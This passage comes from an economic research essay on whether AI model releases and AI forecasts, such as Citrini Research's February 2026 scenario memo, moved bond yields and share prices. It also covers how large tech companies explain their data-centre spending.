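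The fall in yields around the 17 good-news releases held up in most other checks. Leaving out any single date made little difference, including 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 1 appeared. Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed four days earlier, which could also have moved yields. With two or three dates left out, yields still fell, but the fall was sometimes no longer statistically significant. The result for longer-term bonds also held when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they drew the random dates only from days with scheduled events, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and technology conferences. Yields fell around good-news releases in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, though each year had few releases.

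In an earlier version of the paper, from September 2025, Andrews and Farboodi used the median change in yields around 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, including some by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. They had expected unusually large movements in either direction, but the movements were of ordinary size and tended to be downward. In that version they used Metaculus only to describe how forecasts had changed, and in the later one they used it to sort releases. This is a reason for some caution, because a split that researchers add after seeing the main result deserves less weight than one they planned in advance.

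### Why yields might fall on good news

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI releases move the prices of bonds that have no direct connection to AI. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, quoted the paper's September abstract and answered the question in the paper's title with "No". Both readings are possible because a fall in yields is evidence that investors' views changed, but doesn't identify which views.

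The simplest model treats all investors as one person. In this model, lower yields mean that investors expect consumption to grow more slowly or think an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) is less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that an average release would have cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or cut the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these cuts add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

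Extinction or limitless abundance would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in the probability investors assign to either outcome should leave the ratio of the bonds' prices unchanged. The ratio rose at long maturities, so a change in those probabilities cannot be the whole explanation. Something else must also have changed, possibly expected inflation.

Other economists have proposed explanations for why yields could fall even as investors become more optimistic about AI. In Caleb Maresca's model, AI moves wealth towards people who own shares. People who hold safe bonds expect to consume less, even though the economy grows faster, so they save more. Ricardo Caballero notes that rich households save a larger share of their income. If AI makes them richer, they save more, and the extra demand for safe assets pushes yields down.

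A third explanation concerns the government's finances. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron point out that tax revenue responds to growth much more than spending does. According to the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth would therefore make US debt safer, and investors would accept a lower yield on it. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would lower yields by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced it in. They found that the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days around 17 releases. If the relationship is roughly proportional, that fall corresponds to about 0.013 points of extra growth per release, whereas in the simplest model a fall in yields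 implies lower growth.

If US debt had become safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price around the releases, which is evidence against the fiscal explanation but not decisive. Jessica and Jonathan Wachter use technology companies' investment instead of bond yields, and infer that expected growth is high but very uncertain.

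If good news lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but none of these explanations accounts for why yields hardly changed around the 13 releases that moved the AI date later. The most likely reason is that these releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good-news releases and by 0.5 points around the other 13. Almost all of this change came in 2022 and 2023, after which the probability was above 95% and had little room to rise.

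### Open and closed models

All the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample came from companies whose flagship models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the company's own service. Björkegren's sample also included open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. It contained 24 closed and 23 open models released between November 2022 and August 2025.

In the fifteen trading days after the release of a closed model, the 30-year Treasury yield was 13 to 18 basis points lower than before the window opened, adjusting for its trend, while after the release of an open model it was 11 to 15 basis points higher. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the effect was roughly zero. The fall around closed models and the gap between closed and open models were more robust than the rise around open models, which was sometimes hard to distinguish from the general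 trend.

Open models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, and many are Chinese, but neither difference accounted for the pattern. Björkegren suggests that investors may expect the profits from open models to go to different people. Open models might also encourage more companies to borrow for their own AI projects, which would push interest rates up. Another possibility is that open and closed releases happened to coincide with different bond market conditions.

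Björkegren found that the direction of the Metaculus change made no consistent difference to yields. This conflicts with what Andrews and Farboodi found using the same Metaculus question.

Mixing open and closed models probably explains much of the conflict. If impressive closed models lowered yields by 10 basis points and impressive open ones raised them by 10, a group with equal numbers of each would show no average effect, even though investors had reacted to every release. When Björkegren looked only at closed models, yields fell further around those that brought the AI date forward, as Andrews and Farboodi found, but the estimate was extremely imprecise.

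Andrews and Farboodi's analysis of a larger sample weakens this explanation. They added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open, and yields still fell around the good-news releases, though the result was less statistically significant. However, the enlarged sample had about two closed models for every open one, while Björkegren's was almost evenly balanced.

The two lists also differ in which closed releases they include and how they date them. Andrews and Farboodi included five releases from after Björkegren's sample ended. They dated OpenAI's o1 to its preview in September 2024, while Björkegren used the full release that December. They dated xAI's Grok 1.5 to May 2024, and Björkegren dated it to March. Each group has so few releases that a handful of these choices can change the result.

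Their statistical methods also differ. Björkegren estimated the gap between the two groups directly, with conventional standard errors, whereas Andrews and Farboodi mainly compared each group with random dates. The length of the window is less likely to explain why their results differ, because both studies measured the change in the Metaculus date over 15 trading days on each side of a release, and Andrews and Farboodi found their strongest results when they used a window of that length for yields.

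Andrews and Farboodi provide better evidence on closed models, because they study more of them and do not mix them with open models. Their paper does not show that AI progress in general lowers interest rates, since open models are also progress.

### Winners and losers among shares

Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement around the same releases in the S&P 500 or in shares of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. An index can stay flat while some of its companies' shares rise and others fall, so Borri and colleagues looked for differences between companies.

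They built a weekly index of AI use from the growth in text processed, money spent and number of users at OpenRouter, a company that passes its users' requests to more than 400 AI models. They then measured how strongly each American company's share price had moved with that index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for the market. Some companies' results were unexpected. AppLovin, which makes advertising software, had the highest exposure in the S&P 500, and the travel company Expedia also ranked near the top. The chip maker AMD and the vaccine maker Moderna were among the lowest. On average, the exposure of high-technology companies was close to zero.

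For each model release, the study compared shares in the most exposed fifth of companies with shares in the least exposed fifth. It covered 29 releases from providers it classed as frontier (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 from others, including xAI. From the day of a frontier release to five trading days later, the high-exposure shares outperformed by 1.7%. Adjusting for the market and other standard influences on share prices reduced this to 0.9%, which was significant only at the 10% level. For the other releases, the gap was 1%, falling to a statistically insignificant 0.25% or so after adjustment.

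The unadjusted 1.7% overstates the effect of a release, because high-exposure shares outperformed by 0.6% even in an average week. The adjustment only partly corrects for this. It estimates normal share behaviour over nearly a year, and any period of that length in these years contained about a dozen major releases, so the estimate already includes reactions to AI news.

As with bond yields, the gap between high- and low-exposure shares began to open before frontier releases, and it levelled off about five days after them. In weeks without a frontier release, high-exposure shares still outperformed low-exposure shares by an average of 0.34%. Investors were evidently also learning about AI or changing their minds about it between releases. They could have been responding to company results, their own use of the tools or published forecasts, but the study cannot separate these influences.

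### DeepSeek and the date of the news

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open model that works through problems step by step before answering. Anyone could test it that day. On 27 January, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, a record at the time. Press reports attributed the fall to DeepSeek and to the doubts it raised about how much American companies were spending on AI.

An event study needs one date, and Borri and colleagues list two: the release on 20 January, and 27 January, which they describe as the date the American market recognised the news. They use the release date, but US markets were closed that day for a public holiday, so they count from 21 January. This makes the 27th the fourth trading day after the start. The crash therefore falls outside a window that ends one trading day after that start, but inside one that ends five trading days after it.

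Using 27 January instead would solve that problem but create a worse one, because the only reason to choose that date is that prices fell on it. A researcher who picks dates for their large price movements will always find large movements, so comparing those dates with random ones is meaningless.

The crash also affects the measurement of other releases. Andrews and Farboodi's main sample excludes DeepSeek but includes Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (30 January) and OpenAI's o3-mini (31 January). Any move in bond yields on 27 January therefore counts as part of the run-up to those two releases.

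R1's abilities did not change between the 20th and the 27th, so the delay must have come from investors. They may have needed a week to test the model and read the technical report, or many of them may have acted only when others began to discuss what it meant for chip sales. In the second case, the commentary itself affected at least the timing of the reaction. It is not possible to tell from prices alone whether investors reacted slowly to the model or quickly to an argument about it.

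### The crowd forecast as a gauge

Andrews and Farboodi split model releases by the change in the Metaculus date. They used that change as a rough measure of which models impressed people, because a list of release dates does not record this. Yields fell when the date moved earlier and not when it moved later, but this does not show that the forecast moved markets. Investors and forecasters could both have been reacting to the model itself.

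The timing also gives no evidence that the change in the forecast caused yields to fall. Andrews and Farboodi expected Metaculus users to react more slowly than financial markets because they have no money at stake. Yields also began to fall well before the releases. The changes in the forecast and in yields cover the same few weeks, so comparing them cannot establish which came first. Even if the forecast had moved first, Metaculus users might have noticed the same leaks slightly earlier than bond traders.

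These studies examine the periods when capability news (C in the spending model) is most abundant, so a release window is about the worst time to measure the effect of forecasts (b).

The fall in bond yields was also probably too small to have decided whether companies built data centres, even if forecasts caused all of it. Yields on the bonds of financially sound companies fell along with Treasury yields around good-news releases. For a company borrowing $10 billion to build data centres, a fall of 10 basis points saves about $10 million a year.

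Forecasts published on days without an important model release offer a better test. One example is the scenario about AI and the economy that Citrini Research published in February 2026.

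## Market reactions to forecasts and scenarios

Citrini Research, a small firm founded by James van Geelen in 2023, publishes investment research in a newsletter. On Sunday 22 February 2026 it released *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The memo, dated 30 June 2028, is an imaginary history of an economic collapse set off by AI. By that date in the scenario, American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

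In the story, companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on more AI. The workers then spend less, so the companies that sold to them cut jobs and buy AI too. Customers of software companies build their own programs. AI shopping agents ruin DoorDash by checking every delivery app for the lowest price. They also avoid card fees, which hurts Mastercard and American Express. Software companies default on loans from private investment funds, and by 2028 even the mortgages of well-paid borrowers look doubtful.

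The preface called this "a scenario, not a prediction". At the end, Citrini Research reminded readers that it was really February 2026, that share prices were near their record high, and that some of these events would certainly not happen.

### The fall on 23 February

On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones index fell 1.7%, or 822 points, according to the *Stock Market Update* (2026) from Briefing.com, a market news service. A fund that tracks software companies lost 4.7%. American Express fell 7.2%, the card lender Capital One 8.8% and the private investment firm KKR 8.9%. IBM lost 13.1%, its worst day since October 2000.

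Some reporters linked the falls to the memo the same day. In Bloomberg's *S&P 500 slides as fresh AI worries hit financials*, Maranz listed Blackstone, American Express, DoorDash, Uber and Salesforce among companies whose shares were falling after Citrini Research had discussed them. Rennison, in *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street*, reported more cautiously that people were citing the memo as one factor. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the dip might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". According to Oninvest's *Alchemist who earned 200*, Van Geelen told Bloomberg that he would not have made the memo free if he had known that shares would react. He thought it had given already worried investors a worst case to focus on.

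Other reports on the same day did not mention Citrini Research. CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) and The National's *US markets end lower amid revived tariff concerns and AI displacement fears* (2026) both attributed the fall in US stocks to trade policy and general anxiety about AI.

The memo contained almost no news, as the economist Paul Krugman pointed out in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. He compared it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners who took it for a news bulletin. The memo is therefore a good test of whether a story can move prices without new facts about what AI systems can do, but only if nothing else moved the same prices that day.

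### What else happened

President Trump had given investors a separate reason to sell. On Friday the Supreme Court had struck down most of his tariffs. He responded with a temporary 10% tariff on imports from around the world and raised it to 15% on Saturday. On Monday morning he threatened more tariffs on countries that tried to reopen their trade deals, hours after reports that the European Union had paused approval of its deal. Shares in companies that import a lot fell, with the furniture retailer Williams-Sonoma down 6.0% and Nike down 3.6%.

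On Monday Anthropic wrote on its blog that Claude Code could automate much of the work of modernising programs in COBOL, an old language that banks, insurers and governments still use on IBM's large computers. Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) linked the fall in IBM's shares to that post. The memo does not mention IBM, as heise online's *Nervous stock markets* pointed out.

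Several other sectors also had news. Shares in cybersecurity companies such as CrowdStrike were already falling on Friday, after Anthropic added a security feature to Claude. Maranz reported that OpenAI had told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030, after earlier speaking of more than $1.4 trillion. Maranz also reported that Citigroup's strategists had downgraded technology shares. The week before, the investment firm Blue Owl had restricted withdrawals from a fund, which hurt its competitors' shares.

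Mistakes about which companies the memo named made its link to the market falls look stronger than it was. In *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, Small (2026) wrote that many companies in the memo had "tanked", then listed share-price falls at Datadog, CrowdStrike, Zscaler and IBM, none of which the memo names.

Investors had also been selling the supposed losers from AI for months. On Friday 30 January Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude, one of which did legal work such as reviewing contracts. The following Tuesday the legal publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer each lost more than a tenth of their value. Lawyers could try the product, so the sell-off was a response to capability news, although it came two trading days later. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 dropped 1.6% on 12 February as investors looked for more companies that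 AI might harm. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, calculated that software shares fell by almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026.

The S&P 500 had a larger one-day fall amid worries about AI ten days before the memo existed, so the later fall is no evidence that the memo affected the index.

The timing of Monday's fall does little to show what caused it either. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers, noted that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose before it dropped. By 11.06 in New York it was down 1.2%, slightly more than its loss at the close. Investors who had read the memo on Sunday and believed it could have sold at the opening, so the drop may have been a reaction to something later, such as Trump's threat. But the memo may also have reached most traders only during the morning, as they looked for an explanation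 for the fall in certain shares and passed it to one another.

### One abnormal return, worked through

American Express is a better case than IBM, because no AI company announced a product for the card business that day. Its shares closed at $321.24, down $24.94 from $346.18, a return of −7.2%. The market's return was −1.04%. Suppose that American Express usually moves 1.2% for every 1% the market moves and has no drift of its own. Then

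expected return = 1.2 × (−1.04%) = −1.25%

abnormal return = −7.20% − (−1.25%) = −5.95%

So about six of the seven percentage points were specific to American Express or to companies like it.

Using the industry as the benchmark gives a smaller figure. At one point on Monday, according to an earlier *Stock Market Update* from Briefing.com, financial companies in the S&P 500 were down 3.4% on average, while American Express was down 7.6%. If American Express shares usually move one for one with the sector, the abnormal return at that moment was −4.2%. But the sector includes Visa, Mastercard, Capital One, KKR and Blackstone, all of which the memo named, so it has the same fault as an index of a company's rivals. Subtracting the sector's fall is correct if tariffs or Blue Owl's troubles pulled those shares down, but not if the memo did. Choosing between −4% and −6% therefore requires knowing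 how much of the fall the memo caused, which is what the calculation was meant to estimate.

Either figure is large for one day, but neither shows the cause. However, Briefing.com attributed the fall in card companies' shares to fear that AI would reduce spending by people with high incomes, which was the memo's argument about American Express. Investors had heard for months that AI threatened software, but the idea that it threatened card companies by reducing their customers' earnings was much less familiar.

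### Companies the memo named, and similar ones it did not

If readers sold shares in companies because the memo named them, those shares should have fallen further than shares in similar companies it left out. The table gives the day's changes from Briefing.com and Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil*.

| Business | Named in the memo | Not named |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment firms | KKR −8.9%, Blue Owl −3.4% | Ares −7.0% |
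| Cards and card lending | Capital One −8.8%, American Express −7.2%, Mastercard −5.8%, Visa −4.5% | |
| Software | | Datadog −11.3%, CrowdStrike −9.9%, AppLovin −9.1%, Oracle −4.6%, Microsoft −3.2% |
| Travel booking | | Expedia −7.4% |

Among the investment firms, being named in the memo made no visible difference. The two named firms fell by an average of 6.1%, less than Ares, which the memo did not name. In software, where the memo named Salesforce and ServiceNow, some of the day's worst falls were at companies it did not name. The card companies lack a good comparison. JPMorgan, a large card issuer that the memo did not name, fell by as much as 4.6% during the day, but it is mainly a bank and was about to present its spending plans to investors.

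These comparisons are weak. Market reports list the shares that moved most, so an unnamed company whose shares hardly moved would not appear in them. The memo also described whole industries. It named no travel websites but predicted that AI agents would replace them, so a reader who was convinced had reason to sell Expedia. Equal falls at KKR and Ares could mean that the memo had no effect or that it affected both equally. The comparison can measure only the additional effect of being named.

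The relative falls in card companies' shares are the best evidence in the day's prices that some investors were trading on the memo's reasoning, though there are other explanations. In the memo, American Express suffers most because it depends on well-paid office workers, and Visa recovers some of its losses because it is better placed for payments in digital currency. On Monday American Express fell further than Mastercard, and Mastercard further than Visa. But three companies would fall in that order one time in six by chance, and Capital One, which fell furthest, does not fit the pattern. American Express and Capital One also lend to their customers, while Visa and Mastercard mostly process payments, so any fear of a recession would hurt the lenders more.

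### How old news can move a share price

A news story can move a share price without adding any facts. *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (Huberman and Regev, 2001) studies EntreMed, a small biotechnology company with the rights to an experimental cancer treatment. On Sunday 3 May 1998, the New York Times ran a front-page story about the treatment. EntreMed's shares had closed at about $12 on Friday. On Monday they opened at $85 and closed near $52, and they stayed above $30 for the next three weeks. Shares in other biotechnology companies also rose.

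Nature had published the results more than five months earlier, in November, and the Times had covered them then on an inside page. Investors had therefore had months to buy EntreMed because of the research. The change in May was that more people noticed it.

Huberman and Regev could reach that conclusion because their case was simple. One company was involved, the earlier publication had a date, and nothing else that weekend could plausibly have quadrupled the price. The Citrini memo doesn't meet the first two conditions, since it involved dozens of companies, each with a different history of AI worries. The memo was also partly new, because it linked familiar worries into a chain that ran from layoffs to card fees to mortgages. An investor who had never thought about the later links learned something from it, even if it was only an argument.

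The EntreMed case makes it plausible that a widely read memo could move American Express's share price by several per cent, but it doesn't show that this memo did.

### A study of the same days that tested something else

No formal event study of the memo appears to exist. Gong's *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) comes closest. It examined 31 companies around 24 February and attributed the market movements to Anthropic's COBOL announcement. It compared eight technology-services companies, including IBM and Accenture, and sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies with a benchmark of seven software and internet companies.

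Over the three trading days from Monday 23 to Wednesday 25 February, the service companies fell 6.4% relative to the benchmark and the financial companies fell 2.6%. When Gong started the count on the 24th instead, the service companies fell 0.9% and the financial companies rose 0.3%. Nearly all of the fall therefore came on the 23rd, when investors were also reacting to the memo and the tariffs.

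Gong expected COBOL news to hurt companies that charge for maintaining old systems and thought it might help the banks that pay them, because replacing those systems would become cheaper. The service companies' shares did fall, but the financial companies' shares also fell, by about 2.9% relative to software on the Monday. COBOL does not explain the financial companies' fall well. The memo is a better explanation, particularly as American Express and Capital One were both in the financial group. Tariffs and the trouble in private lending would also explain it.

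Gong's benchmark has the same fault, since it contained Salesforce and ServiceNow, which the memo named. The standard errors also treat the sixteen financial companies as independent, although one bad day for banks would lower all their share prices. Gong presents the analysis as exploratory, and its evidence on the effect of the COBOL news is at least suggestive, because the service companies fell more than twice as far as the financial ones.

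### The replies and the rebound

On Tuesday the S&P 500 rose 0.8%, recovering almost three quarters of Monday's loss. The software fund gained 1.9% that day, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026).

Critics of the memo had begun to publish by then. On Tuesday, the trading firm Citadel Securities published *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) by Frank Flight. Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year and that surveys showed no surge in daily use of AI at work. He argued that new technologies usually spread slowly, then fast, then slowly again. If companies tried to replace office workers quickly, he wrote, demand for computing power would push up its price until people were cheaper for some of the work.

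Flight's main objection was that output cannot rise while total spending collapses, because someone must buy whatever an economy produces. This is a fair criticism of what the memo calls "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates in the economy. It is less damaging to the rest of the scenario, since national accounting does not rule out AI investment holding output up at first and the economy then shrinking for two quarters in 2027.

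Krugman argued that higher productivity would lower prices and leave other people with more to spend, unless the losers from AI were unusually deep in debt. He saw no evidence that they were. The CHRO Association's *The blog post that rattled Wall Street* collected further replies. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that AI as capable as the memo assumed would create problems far larger than a recession. The economist Marco Annunziata thought investors really feared that AI would pay off too slowly. The analyst Paul Kedrosky gave the memo some support in Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026), pointing to the "Engels' pause", a period in industrial Britain when output per person grew but wages did not.

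The rebound in prices is as hard to attribute as the fall. The scenario's critics may have contributed, but on the same Tuesday Anthropic announced plug-ins it was developing with established companies, including FactSet and Salesforce's Slack. Reuters' *US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally* (2026) reported that these partners helped lead the recovery. In ThinkAdvisor's *S&P 500 Rebounds as Anthropic Update Tempers AI Angst* (2026), the analyst Adam Crisafulli credited Anthropic's message that it wanted to help such companies, not replace them.

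### Whether the effect lasted

On Wednesday the software fund gained another 3.1%, and Briefing.com's *After Hours Report* (2026) noted that this brought it back to where it had started the week. The three daily changes of −4.7%, +1.9% and +3.1% do cancel out almost exactly. Any effect the memo had on software shares as a group had therefore disappeared within three days, unless other good news offset it.

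Individual companies recovered at different speeds. According to Rennison's figures, Expedia's share price on Tuesday was about 3% below the previous Friday's, while IBM's and Datadog's were still about 10% below. IBM had lost value because of a product announcement, so a slower recovery makes sense. Datadog's is harder to explain, and three companies' prices on one day are too little evidence for a general conclusion.

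Attention effects do not always reverse quickly, since EntreMed's shares kept much of their gain for weeks. But the quick reversal after the memo limits how much the memo can have affected the economy. Investors also did not turn against AI afterwards. In September, AFP's *Slow the AI race* (2026) described optimism about AI as the main cause of the stock market's gains over the past year.

### Whether anyone invested differently

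Share prices affect how much companies can raise, what they pay to borrow and how they are run. A company that sells new shares raises less money when the price is low, lenders may ask for more interest, and directors may come under pressure to change course. A three-day fall has very little effect on any of these, since few companies are selling shares that week.

The memo describes the last of these channels. In its story, shares in companies threatened by AI fall by 40 to 60%, boards demand answers, and managers respond by cutting staff and buying AI. If the memo had caused a lasting fall in real share prices, and real boards had reacted the same way, it would have helped to make its own story come true. This would be Barnesian performativity, and researchers could look for it in board papers and the dates of layoffs. But the fall in software shares as a whole did not last, so the first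 of these conditions was not met for the sector.

The longer decline in software shares is more likely to have influenced investment. The BIS found that investors were withdrawing money from private lending funds, about a third of which had lent to companies that sell software by subscription. Such loans totalled more than $500 billion at the end of 2025. New loans to heavily indebted companies, and private deals generally, had fallen well below their earlier peaks. Fear about what AI would do to software companies may therefore have made it harder for them to borrow. However, these changes took place over the whole winter, and the BIS did not separate fear of future AI from the effects of products that customers were already using.

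None of this would have discouraged data-centre construction, because the memo was pessimistic about nearly everything except AI infrastructure. In its scenario for 2027, Nvidia reports record sales and the large cloud companies spend $150 to $200 billion a quarter on data centres while the rest of the economy shrinks. An investor who believed the memo would have had reason to sell American Express and keep Nvidia. On the Monday morning, Nvidia gave up an early gain and was little changed.

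### Other dates that might serve as tests

AI 2027 came out on 3 April 2025. Trump had announced the "Liberation Day" tariffs the previous afternoon, after American markets closed. The S&P 500 fell by almost 5% on 3 April and by about 6% the next day. No statistical adjustment can separate the scenario's effect on share prices over those two days from that of the tariffs. Subtracting the overall market movement is not enough, because tariffs hurt chip and computer makers differently from other companies, and those are the shares that a forecast about AI should move. AI 2027 also gained most of its readers over the following weeks, so its publication date would have been a poor choice for measuring its effect even in a calm market.

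*The GenAI Divide*, a report from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that 95% of organisations were getting no measurable return from their trials of generative AI. Newspapers picked it up in August 2025, and technology shares fell on 19 August, the day after Fortune covered it. The report had been circulating since July, so the fall followed the press coverage rather than the report's release, as with EntreMed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also said a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI, and investors were waiting for a speech by the head of the Federal Reserve. More fundamentally, the report described results companies already had, so even if it alone had caused the fall, investors would have been reacting to news about AI's usefulness and not to a forecast.

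Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, published the essay *Something Big Is Happening* in the second week of February 2026. He compared the moment to the weeks before the Covid pandemic and warned that AI would soon do to other office jobs what it had done to programming. Tens of millions of people saw the essay. The sell-off of 12 February came in the same week, but it was one of a series that had begun before the essay appeared. The essay's audience grew over several days, so investors did not all learn of it on a single date. It is no better a test of market reaction than the memo, and it named fewer companies whose share prices could be compared.

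Another possible example in Gong's study is a research note Anthropic published on 5 March 2026 about which jobs AI was affecting. Over three days, financial companies fell 3.1% relative to software companies, while the technology service companies hardly moved. But war had broken out in the Middle East in early March, and oil prices were rising sharply. That alone could explain a difference between financial and software companies.

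The AI Futures Project's revision of December 2025 is the cleanest candidate for a test of whether forecasts move markets, because it moved the project's date for full coding automation later mostly as a result of better modelling. If they do, chip shares should have fallen. But the revision came out in the last days of the year, when trading is thin, and few investors may have read it. The project's revisions of April and late 2026 are not clean tests, because both drew on news about AI that investors could have learned from other sources.

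Nobody seems to have done a formal event study of any of these dates, and a study of any single date would probably find nothing. If a chip maker's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2%, a revision would have to move the share price by about 4% in a day to stand out from chance. An effect of 1% would still matter to investors, but to have an 80% chance of detecting it, a researcher would need about (2.8 × 2 ÷ 1)² ≈ 31 similar revisions, each on a day without other important news, and forecasters have published far fewer.

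## The reasons companies give for building data centres

The executives who order data centres explain their reasons every three months, in written filings and on earnings calls, where bank analysts question them. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do most of the spending, about $380 billion in 2025, so their explanations are an obvious place to look for the influence of forecasts. No one appears to have counted their reasons systematically, but four recur. Executives say that customers have signed orders or are waiting for capacity, that rivals might get ahead, that AI systems keep improving as they get larger, and that very capable AI may arrive by a certain date. Only the last is a timeline forecast, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has relied on it most.

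### Orders and shortages

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the five companies' filings to estimate their spending in 2027, which none had announced. For Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, it lists 17 grounds for the estimates, such as leases, customer contracts, unpaid invoices and money already borrowed. None is a date by which AI will reach some level of ability. The list favours contracts because the Wachters were looking for commitments that imply spending, not for motives. But it shows that an outsider can estimate more than a trillion dollars of spending in 2027 from contracts and past growth, without an AI timeline.

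The table lists the main commitments, taken from the Wachters' list and Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Companies give the size of large chip orders in terms of the electric power the chips will draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Company | Orders and commitments, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | OpenAI to use about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's AI chips, starting in 2027; Anthropic to use up to 5 |
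| Alphabet | $462 billion of signed cloud contracts still to deliver |
| Microsoft | $627 billion of contracted business still to deliver; $197 billion of leases, mainly on data centres, that have not started |
| Oracle | Large AI contracts in which customers mostly pay for the chips in advance or supply them |
| Meta | No comparable order book, because it builds mainly for its own apps and AI models |

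Alphabet also says it is short of capacity. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts in April 2026 that cloud revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand. In July, when Alphabet raised its spending plan for the year by $15 billion, its finance chief said it was "still in a supply-constrained environment" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By then its undelivered cloud contracts had reached $514 billion, up from $106 billion a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet's AI capex problem grows*. Unmet demand from paying customers is a good reason to build, whatever anyone thinks about superintelligence.

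Orders do not cover all of the spending, though. Alphabet expected to turn just over half of its $462 billion in orders, or a little over $230 billion, into revenue within 24 months. In April it planned to spend $180 to $190 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, so at least $370 billion over roughly the same period. Some of that will serve Google's own search engine, and the buildings will last much longer than two years. The rest depends on orders that Alphabet expects but does not yet have. In October, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Alphabet's latest filing listed $1.08 trillion of commitments, some stretching past 2031. Committing money that far ahead requires some view of how much AI people will be using by then.

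OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the customers behind Amazon's plans. To Amazon, a contract with OpenAI is evidence of demand, but OpenAI signs it as a bet on how good and how popular its future models will be. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, quoted by the Wachters, expects the industry to be spending "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". If a forecast like that persuaded Anthropic to reserve five gigawatts, Amazon would record the reservation in its accounts as a customer order.

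The cloud companies' filings leave a gap in the evidence because they record a customer's order but not the reasons for it. Those reasons may not be forecasts. Anthropic's sales were growing very fast, and it may simply have needed the chips. The orders are also limited in size. At the Wachters' figure of $10 to $15 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's two gigawatts would cost Amazon $20 to $30 billion, while Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026 alone, on warehouses, robots and satellites as well as AI.

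### Rivals and scaling trends

Pichai made the best-known case for spending ahead of demand on Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). A Barclays analyst asked whether the industry might have built too much by the following year. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He said Alphabet could use any excess equipment elsewhere in the business, whereas failing to be "at the front" would do far more damage.

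The analyst had also asked whether AI models were about to stop improving, perhaps for lack of new training data. Pichai did not defend the scaling trend, the tendency of models to improve as developers train them with more computing power. He said engineers were finding enough other improvements to keep progress going "regardless of how that plays out". So he did not base his case for the spending on a trend that many forecasters treat as their main evidence.

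Pichai's argument doesn't depend on a particular date, which makes it hard to refute, but it also gives no basis for deciding how much to build. Alphabet's capital expenditure was $13 billion in the quarter he was discussing and $44.9 billion in the same quarter two years later. His claim that underinvesting is riskier than overinvesting supports either figure equally well. Something else must have determined the amount, and the growth in cloud orders is the obvious candidate.

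Mark Zuckerberg expressed Meta's fear of rivals in much the same words in October 2025, saying "we want to make sure we're not underinvesting". Bloomberg's *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) connected the remark to his wish to lead a fast-moving race. Of the reasons companies give, fear of rivals is the one through which a forecast could most easily influence investment without being noticed. If one company builds early because it believes in a date, the others may match it even if they think the date is nonsense, as option sellers once had to match prices they thought too low.

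Companies do cite scaling trends, mostly as engineering results from their own work. In July 2026 Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts that a large model for recommending posts and advertisements was improving predictably as it grew. That trend affects Meta's revenue fairly directly, since better recommendations keep people on Instagram for longer, but it doesn't indicate when AI will automate research.

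### Zuckerberg's case for building early

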